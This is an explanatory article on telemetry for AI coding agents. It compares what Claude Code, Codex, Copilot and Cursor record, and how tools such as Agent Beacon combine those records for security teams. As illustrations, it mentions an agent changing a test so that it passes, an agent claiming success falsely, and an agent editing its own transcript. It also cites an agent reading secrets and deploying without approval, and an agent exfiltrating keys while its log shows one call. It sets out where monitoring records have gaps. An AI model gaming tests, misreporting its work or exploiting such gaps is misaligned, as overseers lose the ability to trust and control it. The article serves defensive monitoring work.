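# Open-source telemetry for AI coding agents on developer machines, in CI pipelines and in the cloud

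## What does a coding agent do, and what counts as a record of it?

An AI coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model read and edit files, run commands and call outside tools until a programming task is done. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all work this way. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* notes that such agents run on developers' laptops, in cloud environments and in continuous integration (CI) jobs. CI jobs build and test code automatically, usually on short-lived machines. On a laptop, an agent can run nearly any command its user can.

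Telemetry is the set of records that a program emits about its own activity and sends to a place where people can search them. Several coding agents can emit it, and open-source tools such as Agent Beacon, most of them new, collect it. People want these records because a one-sentence instruction can set off dozens of actions, and the person who typed it may not have watched any of them.

### A failing test

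Take a small session. A developer has a billing program in which one test fails, because the test expects a total of 10.00 and the program returns 9.99. She types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent, which then does the following:

1. reads the test, `test_invoice.py`
2. reads the code under test, `invoice.py`
3. runs the test with the command `pytest`, and it fails
4. edits the rounding in `invoice.py`
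5. runs the test again, and it passes
6. commits the change to git, the system that stores the project's history

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for nearly the same request, except that there the agent runs the tests first.

The model only takes in text and produces text. At each step, its output can include a request in a fixed format, such as a request to read `invoice.py`. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. A tool call is one request by the model that the harness carries out. This session has six tool calls. If the model requests them one at a time, the harness calls the model seven times, and the last call produces the closing message.

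Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness is the obvious place to keep a record. However, a record kept there does not cover what happens inside a command. When the harness runs `pytest`, it gets back the printed output and an exit code, but only the operating system handles the files that the test program opens.

The harness pauses for permission before some tool calls. In Claude Code's Manual mode, file edits and shell commands need approval, so this session could produce four prompts: two for the test runs, one for the edit and one for the commit. The developer can reduce the number of prompts with a rule that always allows a given command. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. From version 2.1.283 on, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode by default, and the developer may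 see no prompts. "Approved" in a log can therefore mean that a person clicked yes, that a rule matched, or that a classifier let the action through, and a log that doesn't distinguish these cases is weak evidence of human review.

Some work happens outside this simple loop. The agent could look up the bug report in the company's issue tracker through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. The program that offers such a tool is called an MCP server, and the harness starts a local one as a process. The agent can also give part of the job, such as finding every place where the program rounds, to a subagent. This is a second conversation with a model, with its own instructions and tool calls. Only a summary returns to the main conversation, so a record of that conversation alone would not include the subagent's searches.

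### What the machine keeps anyway

The session leaves some traces even without telemetry, including a Git commit whose diff is one changed line in `invoice.py`. The diff would be identical if the agent had first changed the test to expect 9.99, run it, got a pass, and then restored the test and fixed the rounding properly. A diff shows the net change between two states of the code, so it leaves out the failed runs, the files read and the abandoned edits between them.

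Claude Code also adds a Co-Authored-By line to its commits, which marks them as an agent's work. But the harness relies on instructing the model to write the line, and users can remove that instruction with a setting, so a commit without the line may still be an agent's work.

Shells such as Bash keep a history of the commands a person types interactively. A command that a harness launches in a non-interactive shell normally leaves no entry, so the history for this session may hold only the command that started the agent. CI output starts once the commit reaches the shared repository. It shows that the test passes on a clean machine, but not how the agent arrived at the fix.

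Many companies also run EDR (endpoint detection and response), security software that watches processes and files on a computer. For the failing test it would record that Python and git started, and when. D'Souza, in *Introducing Beacon*, works through a nastier case. He runs Asymptote Labs, the company behind Agent Beacon, and the case is hypothetical, so it is an advertisement as well as an illustration. A developer asks Cursor to update a unit test for billing retries. Within a minute the endpoint log gains five lines:

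- a text search for "retry"
- a change to the test file
- a read of `.env`, a file where projects tend to keep passwords and keys
- a change to the configuration of the production infrastructure
- a `kubectl` command that deploys to a cluster of servers

Those lines don't show how the commands relate to the request. Read alongside the request, the last three look alarming, though the same `kubectl` command might be right during an infrastructure incident. D'Souza's agent-aware version of the log adds the request, the tool used for each step and, next to the deployment command, a note that no approval is on record.

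This contrast is slightly overstated, because EDR products usually log which process started which, so an analyst could probably work out that Cursor had launched `kubectl`. But process logs don't include the developer's prompt, which the analyst needs in order to judge the command.

### The parts of a telemetry system

Much of this telemetry follows a standard from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project formed by merging OpenTracing and OpenCensus. OpenTelemetry covers how programs generate, export and collect telemetry, and leaves storage and display to other products. It calls each kind of data a signal. OpenTelemetry's *Signals* lists metrics, logs and traces, plus baggage, which carries context between them, and it treats events as a type of log. Coding agents emit metrics, log events and traces.

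A metric is a number that a program measures as it runs. Anthropic lists counters for tokens (the pieces of text by which vendors bill), cost, sessions, lines of code and tool decisions among Claude Code's metrics. The failing-test session would add to each of these counters, which would show roughly what the fix cost but not which file it changed. A log event records a single occurrence. Claude Code emits one for each prompt, request to the model, error from the model's interface and tool result.

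A trace ties the steps together. It consists of spans, timed records of single operations, and one span can sit inside another. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, which documents GitHub's Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor as of about version 1.143, gives a layout in which the failing-test session would come out roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent copilot
├── chat                       (call to the model)
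├── execute_tool readFile      (test_invoice.py)
├── chat
├── execute_tool readFile      (invoice.py)
├── chat
├── execute_tool runCommand    (pytest, fails)
├── chat
├── execute_tool [edit tool]   (rounding)
├── chat
├── execute_tool runCommand    (pytest, passes)
├── chat
├── execute_tool runCommand    (git commit)
└── chat                       (closing message)
```

The remarks in round brackets are annotations and would not appear in the data by default. Copilot leaves out prompts, replies and tool arguments unless someone turns them on, so the default trace shows three runs of `runCommand` and their durations, but not the commands themselves. Recording this text as well is called content capture, and GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* warns that the text may include code, file contents and user prompts. Claude Code's defaults are similar. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*,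 it exports nothing to a customer's own systems until someone enables telemetry, and prompt text and tool details each require a further setting.

The harness often sends telemetry to storage through a collector, a program that receives the data, may change it, and passes it on. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes the collector as a pipeline of receivers, processors and exporters. A collector on the developer's laptop could receive the session's events, delete the field with her email address, drop some of the events to save space, and send a copy of the rest to each of two destinations. The stored record can therefore contain less than the harness emitted.

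Security teams usually send this telemetry to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where they collect and search logs. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, describes sending Claude Code's events to one. Each event includes the user's identity, a session identifier and a sequence number, so an analyst can put the six tool calls back in order. One type of event records whether the user approved a tool call or it was approved automatically.

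Hooks can also produce a record. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before or after each tool call, regardless of the model's output. A hook that appends one line to a file before each tool call would write six lines for this session. Cursor relies on hooks, whereas Claude Code and Codex can export OpenTelemetry. D'Souza lists Cursor hooks for sessions, prompts, tool use, commands, approvals and file edits.

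The fullest record of a coding agent's work may be the transcript, a plain text file on the developer's laptop. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to this file so that the developer can resume the session later. The transcript includes what the agent read and what the commands printed, whether telemetry is on or off. It was not designed as an archive, though. If the developer forks the session, the harness copies the history under a new session identifier, and anyone who counts tool calls across files may count the same calls twice. *Soei* (2026) describes a system that uses session logs of this kind to observe several agents working on one codebase. It calls the logs vendor-specific and incomplete, with formats that change without notice.

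### From model calls to coding agents

OpenTelemetry's work on language models began in April 2024, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026), when the project formed a working group on generative AI. The group's first task was to trace an application's calls to a language model, which is much simpler than tracing a coding agent. OpenTelemetry's first code library for this covered OpenAI's Python client. It recorded most of what there is to record about a chatbot: the model's settings, token counts, details of the response and, optionally, the text of the chat.

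In March 2025 OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* reported a draft set of standard telemetry names for agents, and work on a common set for frameworks such as CrewAI and LangGraph, which programmers use to build their own agents. Someone who builds an agent this way can add any missing records, but the user of a coding agent mostly gets a finished product, and the vendor has decided what telemetry it emits. By May 2026 OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* was using Copilot in VS Code as its demonstration, and it listed Codex and Claude Code as other tools that export telemetry, with Claude Code's traces still in beta.

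The standard's shared names cover only part of what a coding agent does. Copilot's spans use them for the model, the token counts and the tool, but use GitHub's own names for the git branch, the type of file edit and a hook's decision. The last three are specific to coding, and other vendors can name them differently.

### Who wants the records

Whoever pays the bill wants token counts by team, which metrics can provide without including any text. A developer investigating a fault wants timings and errors. *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The model, a slow tool or a loop of retries could be causing the delay, and a developer can use a trace to tell which. Copilot also exports measurements of how much agent-written code remains after a developer accepts it, which are more useful to managers than for debugging.

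According to D'Souza, security teams also ask which agents are installed and on whose machines, which repositories and credentials the agents can reach, what the agents read, changed and ran, and whether anyone can connect those actions to the original request. Default telemetry is of little use for the later questions. For example, a two-second span named `runCommand` doesn't show whether the command was `pytest` or `kubectl`.

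Researchers want the most detailed records. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts a shallow log, which may hold only the final answer or a pass/fail result, with what it calls deep telemetry: prompts, tool arguments, permission requests, edited files, command outputs, test results, rejected alternatives and human interventions. The purpose is to improve the harness by comparing many runs. For the failing test, a shallow log would record "pass" both for the genuine fix and for a run in which the agent left the test expecting 9.99.

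### Who writes the record

OpenTelemetry exports, hook output and transcripts are self-reported records because they all come from the harness or from commands it runs. The model doesn't necessarily write their contents. If the agent finishes with "the test now passes", that sentence is model output and may be false. The tool result behind it deserves more trust because ordinary program code copied it from what `pytest` printed. It could still be altered, since the transcript is a plain file in the developer's home directory, where an agent with shell access can often write.

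A system-level record, such as the one EDR keeps, comes from the operating system rather than the agent and covers processes, files and network connections. As in D'Souza's example, it can be hard to tell how these events relate to the agent's task. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in the authentication module. The system-level record shows opened files, a run of the compiler and a run of Python among many unrelated events, and a monitor has to determine whether these are a legitimate way of carrying out the request. Self-reported records show the agent's tool calls but can miss what those calls do on the machine. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent runs a script that sends private keys off the machine, and the agent's own log contains only a single tool call.

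## What does a coding agent report about its own actions?

There are four ways to record the agent's first `pytest` run without involving the operating system. The harness can export OpenTelemetry data, it can pass the details to a hook, and it writes the step to its transcript. A gateway, a proxy server between the harness and the model, can log the traffic passing through it. Vendors designed the OpenTelemetry export for company monitoring systems, and by default it contains the least of the four about what the agent did.

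### The four channels

OpenTelemetry export is built into the agent's harness, so the vendor chooses the events and their fields. Customers can only switch parts of the export on or off. Claude Code, for example, has separate switches for metrics, log events and traces, according to Anthropic.

Hooks receive more detail. The harness runs the hook's command and passes it a structured description of the event, and the hook's author decides what to keep. Snowflake's coding agent shares many hook names with Codex, and Snowflake lists the fields its hooks receive. Before a tool call, the hook receives the tool's name, its input and an identifier for the call. After the call, it receives the same fields plus the tool's response. For the test run, these fields should include the command and what `pytest` printed.

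How much of this ends up in a log depends on the script. *Codex CLI Hooks Engine* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, gives an example script that appends the time, session, command and exit code of each failed command to a file in the developer's home directory. In the failing-test session, it would write one line, for the first `pytest` run. The script would not log a failure whose response lacked an exit code, because it assumes zero when the field is missing.

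A hook also runs only where the vendor has built in a call to it. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that until April 2026, Codex ran no hooks for `apply_patch`, the tool it uses to edit files. A hook-based log of the session would have included both test runs but not the edit that fixed the rounding. A user reported the problem on 3 April, and a fix followed within two days. Version 0.124, released later that month, extended hooks to MCP calls.

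By version 0.148.0 in August, Codex could run hooks at the start and end of a session, for prompts and permission requests, before and after tool calls and subagent runs, and when the harness condenses a long conversation. That version also added hooks that the agent does not wait for (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). These suit logging because a slow log server no longer delays the agent, but the agent may be several steps ahead by the time the record exists.

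Codex's safeguard against malicious hooks can interrupt logging. Codex stores a hash of each hook the user has trusted and, according to OpenAI, skips new or changed hooks until someone reviews them. A team that updates its logging hook could therefore lose records from every laptop where the developer hasn't yet approved the new version. Hooks that an organisation installs through managed settings avoid this because Codex trusts them by policy.

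Claude Code saves transcripts under `~/.claude/projects` without any setup, and they contain the text that the telemetry leaves out. Anthropic treats the transcript format as internal to Claude Code, so any release can break a program that reads them. Codex keeps a comparable file at `~/.codex/history.jsonl` if history is on.

Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. It runs this cleanup in the background, at most once per session. An investigator who looks into the rounding fix six weeks later will probably find the commit but no transcript. If nobody has started Claude Code on that laptop since the fix, however, no cleanup will have run and the file will still be there.

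A gateway works with any agent that lets its user change the address it sends model requests to. Codex has the setting `openai_base_url`, which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends for use with a proxy, and Claude Code has `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. With every request, the gateway receives the conversation so far, including the harness's instructions to the model and all earlier tool results. In the failing-test session, it would receive seven requests. The reply to the third contains the model's tool call to run `pytest`, and the fourth request contains the output.

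The gateway can't observe most of what happens on the laptop between two requests. It has no direct record of the permission prompt. The pause between the third reply and the fourth request includes both the test run and the time the developer took to click yes, and the gateway's log can't separate them. If the session had crashed right after the commit, the result of the commit would never have reached the gateway. The tool results that do reach it are as the harness reported them, so a gateway's log is independent evidence of what the agent sent and received, but not of what happened on the machine.

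### One test run in Claude Code's events

Of the agents compared here, Claude Code has the most detailed public reference for its telemetry. With log export on and all content settings off, the failing-test session should produce one `user_prompt` event, seven `api_request` events, six `tool_decision` events and six `tool_result` events. Claude Code adds an `assistant_response` event for each model reply that includes text. The events that concern the first `pytest` run would look roughly like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

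```
user_prompt     prompt.id=7f3a   prompt_length=20

api_request     prompt.id=7f3a   request_id=req_03
                output_tokens=85   duration_ms=2900

tool_decision   prompt.id=7f3a   request_id=req_03   tool_use_id=t_03
                tool_name=Bash   decision=accept   source=user_permanent

tool_result     prompt.id=7f3a   request_id=req_03   tool_use_id=t_03
                tool_name=Bash   success=false   duration_ms=2140
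                error_type=ShellError
```

All four events have the same `prompt.id`, which Claude Code assigns to a prompt and everything that follows it until the next prompt. Searching for that value returns the whole session here because the developer typed only one prompt. The `tool_use_id` belongs to one tool call and connects the decision with the result. Claude Code also passes the `tool_use_id` to hooks and writes it to the transcript, so an analyst with all three records can match them call by call. From version 2.1.310, tool events also have the `request_id` of the model response that contained the call.

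The log shows that the agent ran a shell command with the Bash tool, that the developer approved it, and that it failed after about two seconds. It doesn't include the command itself. The `tool_result` event gives the sizes of the input and result in bytes, which might distinguish a one-word command from a long script but wouldn't identify either. The log is less specific about MCP calls. If the agent had looked up the bug report in an issue tracker that the developer had connected herself, the log would name the tool only as `mcp_tool`.

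Some of the names in Claude Code's telemetry can be misleading. Claude Code logs a `user_prompt` event both when a person types a prompt and when it starts a turn on its own. The sequence number counts events per process, not per session. If a developer closes Claude Code and later resumes the session, the count restarts at zero, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the sequence number only to break ties.

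Claude Code's events also don't always identify the user. They include an email address if the developer signs in with a Claude account. When Claude Code uses a plain API key, or reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or a similar cloud service, the only identifiers are one for the session and a random one for the installation, so the company has to add the developer's name itself.

### The same run as spans

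Traces take more effort to turn on, because they are still in beta and need a switch of their own. With tracing on, the same test run appears as part of a tree:

```
claude_code.interaction                     (the whole request)
├── ...
├── claude_code.llm_request                 (reply asks for pytest)
├── claude_code.tool                        (Bash)
│   ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user    (waiting for approval)
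│   └── claude_code.tool.execution          (running the test)
├── claude_code.llm_request                 (model gets the failure)
└── ...
```

The trace records the time spent waiting for approval separately from the time spent running the tool. If the developer took 40 seconds to approve a command and the test ran for 2 seconds, the `claude_code.tool` span lasts 42 seconds and its two child spans record the wait and the run. A subagent's model requests and tool calls sit under the tool span that started it, so the trace includes searches that never reach the main conversation. Claude Code also passes the trace's identity to the shell commands it runs, so a program with its own OpenTelemetry support can add its spans to the same tree. This is more useful in automated jobs than on a laptop.

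When a command fails, Claude Code sets the standard error status on the execution span. The `claude_code.tool` span above it always ends with no status, so a search for `claude_code.tool` spans with errors won't find the failure.

From version 2.1.268, Anthropic lists a field that the trace includes by default and the log events lack. It names the first program in a shell command if that program is on a fixed list, and otherwise shows `other`. The commit in the failing-test session would appear as `git`. This helps a little, but because the field covers only the first program, a command that changed into a directory and then deployed to a cluster would not show up as a deployment. The field also doesn't show whether the agent used `git` to commit a fix or delete a branch.

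### What the content settings add

Each kind of text has its own setting, which is off by default. The table covers the events above, the tool span, and two events that appear only when a setting is on.

| Record | Contents by default | What a setting adds |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | length of the prompt | the prompt text (`OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`) |
| `assistant_response` | length of the reply, model | the reply text (`OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES`) |
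| `api_request` | model, token counts, estimated cost, duration | real names of custom subagents, third-party plugins and MCP servers (`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`) |
| `tool_decision` | tool name, accept or reject, source of the decision | the command or other main parameters (`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`) |
| `tool_result` | tool name, success, duration, error category, sizes | the command, file paths and other arguments, the full error message, the commit's identifier (`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`) |
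| `claude_code.tool` span | tool name, duration, first program in the command | the command and file path (`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`); file contents and output (`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`) |
| `api_request_body`, `api_response_body` | nothing | the whole request and response (`OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`) |

The setting for replies follows the one for prompts unless someone sets it separately, so a company that turns on prompt text also collects the model's answers by default. Another setting, `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS`, concerns the organisation's own policy, not the agent's actions.

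`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is the most useful setting for an investigation. With it on, the log of the failing-test session would include both `pytest` commands, the paths of both files, the text of the rounding edit and the `git commit` command. From version 2.1.269, the event for the commit also has fields for the commit's identifier and branch. An analyst can trace a suspicious line in the repository to its commit, then to the session and, if prompt logging was also on, to the request behind it.

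The raw bodies contain roughly what a gateway would log, but the harness writes them. They include the whole conversation each time, so Anthropic treats turning them on as consent to everything the other content settings would reveal.

### Where the record stops short

Even with every setting turned on, Claude Code's log is incomplete. It records shell commands in full, but it cuts each of a tool's other arguments to 512 characters and limits all the arguments of one call to about 4,000. The rounding edit fits within these limits, but when the agent creates a 300-line file, the log contains only the file's path and a fragment of its text. If that file is a script and the agent runs it, the log contains the complete command that started the script but only part of the script itself, which is what an investigator would most want to read.

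Claude Code writes file contents and command output to the trace, in a `tool.output` record on the tool span. Each field is limited to 60 KB by default, to fit storage systems that accept at most 64 KB per value. Administrators can raise the limit in version 2.1.214 and later. Claude Code marks the fields it truncates and gives their original length.

Claude Code writes no `tool.output` record for some calls, and nothing marks which calls these are. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* stated in May 2026 that the setting adds full tool input and output, but the current reference lists exceptions. Claude Code writes no such record when the agent reads an image or a PDF, when it rereads an unchanged file, or when a web search moves to the background. It records file edits only if `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is also set, and results from MCP tools and web pages only from version 2.1.283.

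The most important exception is that Claude Code writes the record only when a tool call succeeds, so a call that ends in an error has no record. If a failing `pytest` counts as an error, as the category `ShellError` suggests, the trace contains the output of the passing run but not of the failing run, which would show that the test expected 10.00 and got 9.99. Those lines may still appear in the full error message on the `tool_result` event or in the body of the next model request, but only if someone had also turned on the settings for those.

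Many models reason before they answer or call a tool. Claude Code leaves this reasoning out of `assistant_response` events and redacts it from the raw bodies, whatever the customer has configured. The log can therefore show that the agent changed the code and left the test alone, but not whether the model considered changing the test.

Records can also be lost during export. Claude Code sends log events and spans in batches every five seconds, and metrics every minute. According to Anthropic, if an export fails while a developer's own program is running Claude Code through the company's software kit, Claude Code drops the data and the agent keeps running normally. By default, the program gets no error message. If something kills the process, Claude Code loses any data it hasn't sent. A session that ends in a crash can therefore lack records of its last few seconds, which may be the ones that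 explain the crash.

### Who approved the command?

A `tool_decision` event has a `source` field that is meant to show who or what made the decision, and its values for human choices are fairly precise. If the developer approves the first `pytest` run and ticks the option not to be asked again, the source is `user_permanent`. Approving without ticking that option gives `user_temporary`, and refusing gives `user_reject`.

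The second `pytest` run matches the rule that she has just saved, and its source is `config`. Anthropic lists eight kinds of automatic decision that share this value:

- the project's settings
- the user's own allow and deny rules
- the organisation's managed policy
- flags on the command line
- the active permission mode
- the classifier model in auto mode
- permission that the user gave earlier for the rest of the session
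- the tool being inherently safe

Claude Code also reports `config` when the permission request fails, for example because a program that was supposed to answer it returned something invalid. So `config` on a shell command could mean that the developer considered the command five minutes earlier, or that nobody ever did. The values that indicate a human decision are also inconsistent across settings. In scripted sessions, but not at a terminal, later calls that match a saved rule keep the source `user_permanent`. Counting these events to measure human review therefore gives a higher figure for scripts than for people doing the same work at a terminal.

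Version 2.1.301 added fields to the event for the classifier's verdict and the permission mode, so an analyst can pick out the calls that the classifier allowed. Blocked calls are harder to interpret because a classifier check that fails partway can also end as "block". If a call is refused without a classifier verdict, no field shows which rule or setting refused it.

For a short time, in versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, Claude Code could emit a `safety_event` that filled most of this gap. The event gave the reason for a decision and where the relevant rule was stored. If the organisation's policy had refused a command, the event would have contained `rule:policySettings`. It could also name a built-in check, such as the one for dangerous deletions, and count the network connections that the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) had refused.

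Version 2.1.312 doesn't send the event, and no setting brings it back. Anthropic also turned it off in the five versions that had it. Claude Code periodically fetches a list from Anthropic of which features should be on or off, and a session on one of those versions stops sending the event after its next fetch. Sessions that don't fetch the list, such as those on Amazon Bedrock, can keep sending it. Two laptops with the same version of Claude Code could therefore produce different records, and one could stop recording the event in the middle of a session without anyone installing anything.

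A security team with an alert built on `safety_event` would have stopped seeing refusals, and couldn't have told from the alert alone whether the agents had simply attempted nothing forbidden that week. Anthropic now directs people to `tool_decision`, but acknowledges that this event doesn't always show which check refused a call.

Smaller changes can also mislead people. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code labelled every model request that followed an MCP call with the name of the MCP server. It now labels only the requests that use the call's result, so measured MCP usage drops after the upgrade even if developers work exactly as before. Version 2.1.287 added a second copy of the prompt text, `prompt_text`, because some databases treat the dot in `prompt.id` as a sign of nesting and can lose the separate `prompt` field. A company that strips prompts from its logs by field name now has to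 strip both fields.

Products that read these records have to be updated when an agent changes what it records. Claude Code began recording the results of MCP tools and web searches in version 2.1.283, in a field named `output`. The monitoring company Fiddler lists as a known issue that its software looks for `content` instead, so the tool's output is empty in Fiddler and the text appears among the tool's inputs. Much of what the open-source tools do is translate between formats, and each of them has to handle changes like this for every agent it supports.

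### How other agents compare

Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot also export OpenTelemetry data, but only once someone configures them to. They differ from Claude Code in which text they include by default and in which signal has the useful detail.

| | Claude Code (2.1.312) | Codex CLI (May 2026) | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt by default | length only | length only | no text |
| Text from tool calls by default | none | a snippet of the output | no arguments |
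| Record of approvals | `config`, `hook` and four values for user choices | approved or denied, by config or by user | an event when a user accepts or rejects an edit |
| Detail is mainly in | log events, with traces in beta | log events | traces |

The difference most likely to surprise someone is that Codex redacts the prompt by default but still includes a snippet of tool output in the `codex.tool_result` event. The snippet is useful for the failing test because it may well contain the error. But if the agent had printed the `.env` file from D'Souza's example, part of that file could be in the company's logs, even though nobody had asked for content capture.

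Codex gives less detail on approvals. Its `codex.tool_decision` event records whether Codex ran or refused the call and whether the decision came from configuration or from the user. Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of a person, and it isn't obvious which of those two sources the event records in that case.

Codex's traces are less informative than its other telemetry. Comet's *Observability for OpenAI Codex with Opik*, a guide to connecting Codex to Comet's own tracing product, warns that Codex exports spans for its internal workings, with names such as `session_loop` and `handle_responses`, but none for its calls to the model. The model's name, the tool names and the durations are attached to those spans, but the prompt and the reply are never included. In Copilot, the trace is the main record. A company that collected only traces from all its agents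 would therefore get a clear picture of Copilot but a poor one of Codex.

"Telemetry" can also mean data that the vendor collects for itself. Codex sends anonymous usage figures to OpenAI by default, and a separate setting turns them off. These figures include the name of the internal tool, such as `shell` or `apply_patch`, but never the command. Claude Code also has a channel to Anthropic that is separate from the export to customers. In both agents, one kind of telemetry can be off while the other is on.

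GitHub describes a Copilot event that records whether the user accepted or rejected an edit, which is useful for judging the quality of the agent's work. Unlike Claude Code's `tool_decision`, it would not show who allowed the agent to run `kubectl`.

Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI are harder to compare. AWS's *Coding Agent Insights*, a set of ready-made dashboards for this kind of data, has set-up guides for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot but not for these two. They may still emit telemetry, since AWS may have started with the agents its customers use most. Cursor relies on hooks, so a record of its work could include the text of commands from the start, whereas Claude Code's default export omits that text until someone turns it on. The Cursor record depends on the hook being installed on each laptop and on Cursor calling it for every kind of action.

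Events with the same name can have different contents, even when they come from the same company's products. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's Claude desktop app, exports events named `user_prompt`, `tool_decision` and `tool_result`, as Claude Code does. But Cowork uses a configuration key on each device, rather than `OTEL_LOG_*` settings, to control whether those events include content. Although current versions send no text when the key is missing, Anthropic says some older versions sent prompts, replies and tool arguments. Two laptops without the key could therefore send very different records to the same collector if they run different versions.

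## How do open-source tools combine the records of different agents?

A company whose developers use Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor can end up with four different descriptions of the same `pytest` run:

| Agent | Channel | How the run appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | log event | `tool_result`, with the tool name `Bash` |
| Codex CLI | log event | `codex.tool_result`, with a tool name such as `shell` |
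| Copilot in VS Code | span | `execute_tool runCommand` |
| Cursor | hook | a command-execution event |

An analyst who wanted every run of `pytest` would need four searches. Tools such as Agent Beacon collect these records and translate them into a normalised schema, a single set of event names and fields. In Beacon's schema, all four should become `command.executed`, so the analyst would need only one search. The translation can't add anything that an agent didn't record.

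### Agent Beacon, step by step

Asymptote Labs launched Beacon in May 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do* (2026). Beacon's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Daily Dose of DS's *Your Agent harness needs runtime security*, a promotional newsletter article from about September 2026, describes how to install Beacon on a Mac. Two commands fetch the program through the package manager Homebrew, and a third, `beacon endpoint install`, sets it up as a background service.

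Beacon first looks for agents it supports. Trove, a similar tool, does this by checking the standard install paths, so it could miss an agent installed elsewhere. Beacon's list of supported agents has grown quickly. D'Souza, in *Agent Visibility Beyond the Endpoint*, counted more than 12 about two and a half weeks after the launch, and Daily Dose of DS reports more than 23. Sessions from agents that aren't on the list will be missing from the log, with nothing there to show the gap.

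Beacon changes the settings of agents with built-in OpenTelemetry export, such as Claude Code and Codex, so that they send their data to `127.0.0.1:4317`. This address refers to the computer itself, so the data stays on the laptop at this stage. An agent normally sends each type of telemetry to one address. If the company was already collecting Claude Code's events centrally, the central collector would stop receiving them unless the local collector forwarded them.

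Claude Cowork can't use this route. According to Help Net Security, an administrator has to configure Cowork's export in Anthropic's console, and the receiving address must be reachable over the public internet. A company therefore has to run a publicly reachable collector, even though the agent works on an employee's own computer.

For Cursor, Beacon installs hooks, and it can record only the details that Cursor passes to them.

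A collector that comes with Beacon then converts the OpenTelemetry events and the hook output into JSON, a common text format for structured data. It writes them to `~/.beacon/runtime.jsonl`, one event per line. Written out as a list, the main fields for the rounding edit in the failing-test session would be roughly these, with invented values:

```
timestamp                    2026-09-02T10:14:07Z
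session.id                   7f3a
harness.name                 claude_code
harness.collection_method    otlp
event.action                 file.modified
event.fidelity               observed
tool.name                    Edit
tool.path                    invoice.py
```

`otlp` is OpenTelemetry's protocol for sending data. The whole session would probably produce two `tool.invoked` events for the files the agent read, three `command.executed` events for the two test runs and the commit, and this one `file.modified` event, plus events for the prompt and the approvals.

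The developer can view the log in a dashboard at `localhost:4321`, which accepts connections only from the same machine. Beacon can also forward the events to a SIEM. At launch, it wrote them in a format that Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system, could read. Within weeks, D'Souza counted more than eight supported SIEMs, including Splunk, Datadog and CrowdStrike Falcon. For Splunk, an administrator supplies the server's address and an access token during installation. Companies can install Beacon on many laptops at once through device-management systems such as Jamf and Fleet.

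Daily Dose of DS tried this with Claude Code and a Python script that crashed when it received an empty list. Claude Code fixed the script in three actions, and Beacon recorded all three with timestamps and the same session identifier. This shows that the pipeline works for one agent in a short session, but not that the records of two agents are comparable, which is Beacon's main selling point.

### What the schema can and can't tell an analyst

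The `fidelity` field in the event above is useful, but the names of its values are slightly misleading. `observed` means that the harness reported the action directly through a structured channel, and `inferred` means that Beacon derived it from weaker evidence, such as a pattern in a log. Beacon didn't monitor `invoice.py` itself in either case. An `observed` event is still self-reported, so if the harness reports an edit that never reached the disk, Beacon will label it `observed`.

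Daily Dose of DS suggests searching for `approval.allowed` events with the fidelity `observed` to find approvals that the agent itself reported. For Claude Code, that search could return approvals that no person gave, because automatic decisions with the source `config` also come directly from the harness. To count human approvals, an analyst still needs Claude Code's original `source` value.

Beacon apparently keeps such values by default, since Help Net Security lists "raw attributes" among the things a company can choose to leave out. Keeping the original fields next to the translated ones uses more space, but it lets someone correct a bad translation later.

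Installing Beacon probably reduces privacy by making Claude Code record text that it would otherwise omit. Claude Code leaves file paths out of its events unless someone turns on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, but the sample event in Daily Dose of DS includes a path, and Help Net Security reports that Beacon records full telemetry by default. Beacon has retention modes that can remove some of this text.

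Empty fields are harder to deal with. Suppose an analyst searches all `command.executed` events for `kubectl`. Copilot doesn't export tool arguments by default, so if Copilot ran a deployment, the event could lack the command and the search would miss it. The analyst would see only Cursor's events and might conclude that only Cursor had touched the cluster. To avoid this, a schema would have to distinguish an empty command from one the agent didn't report, and the analyst would have to check for unreported commands.

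The Beacon build that Help Net Security describes also doesn't monitor processes or the kernel, the core of the operating system. It doesn't collect shell history or broad telemetry from browsers and online services, and it has no general way to show which credential an action used. If the developer typed a `kubectl` command into the terminal herself, Beacon wouldn't record it.

This is narrower than the launch announcement might suggest. D'Souza described a layer of "endpoint activity" that included files, terminals, package managers and credentials. Beacon doesn't monitor processes, so it records most of that activity only if an agent reports it. He told Help Net Security that early partners run Beacon alongside CrowdStrike's EDR, which covers the processes that Beacon doesn't.

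### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

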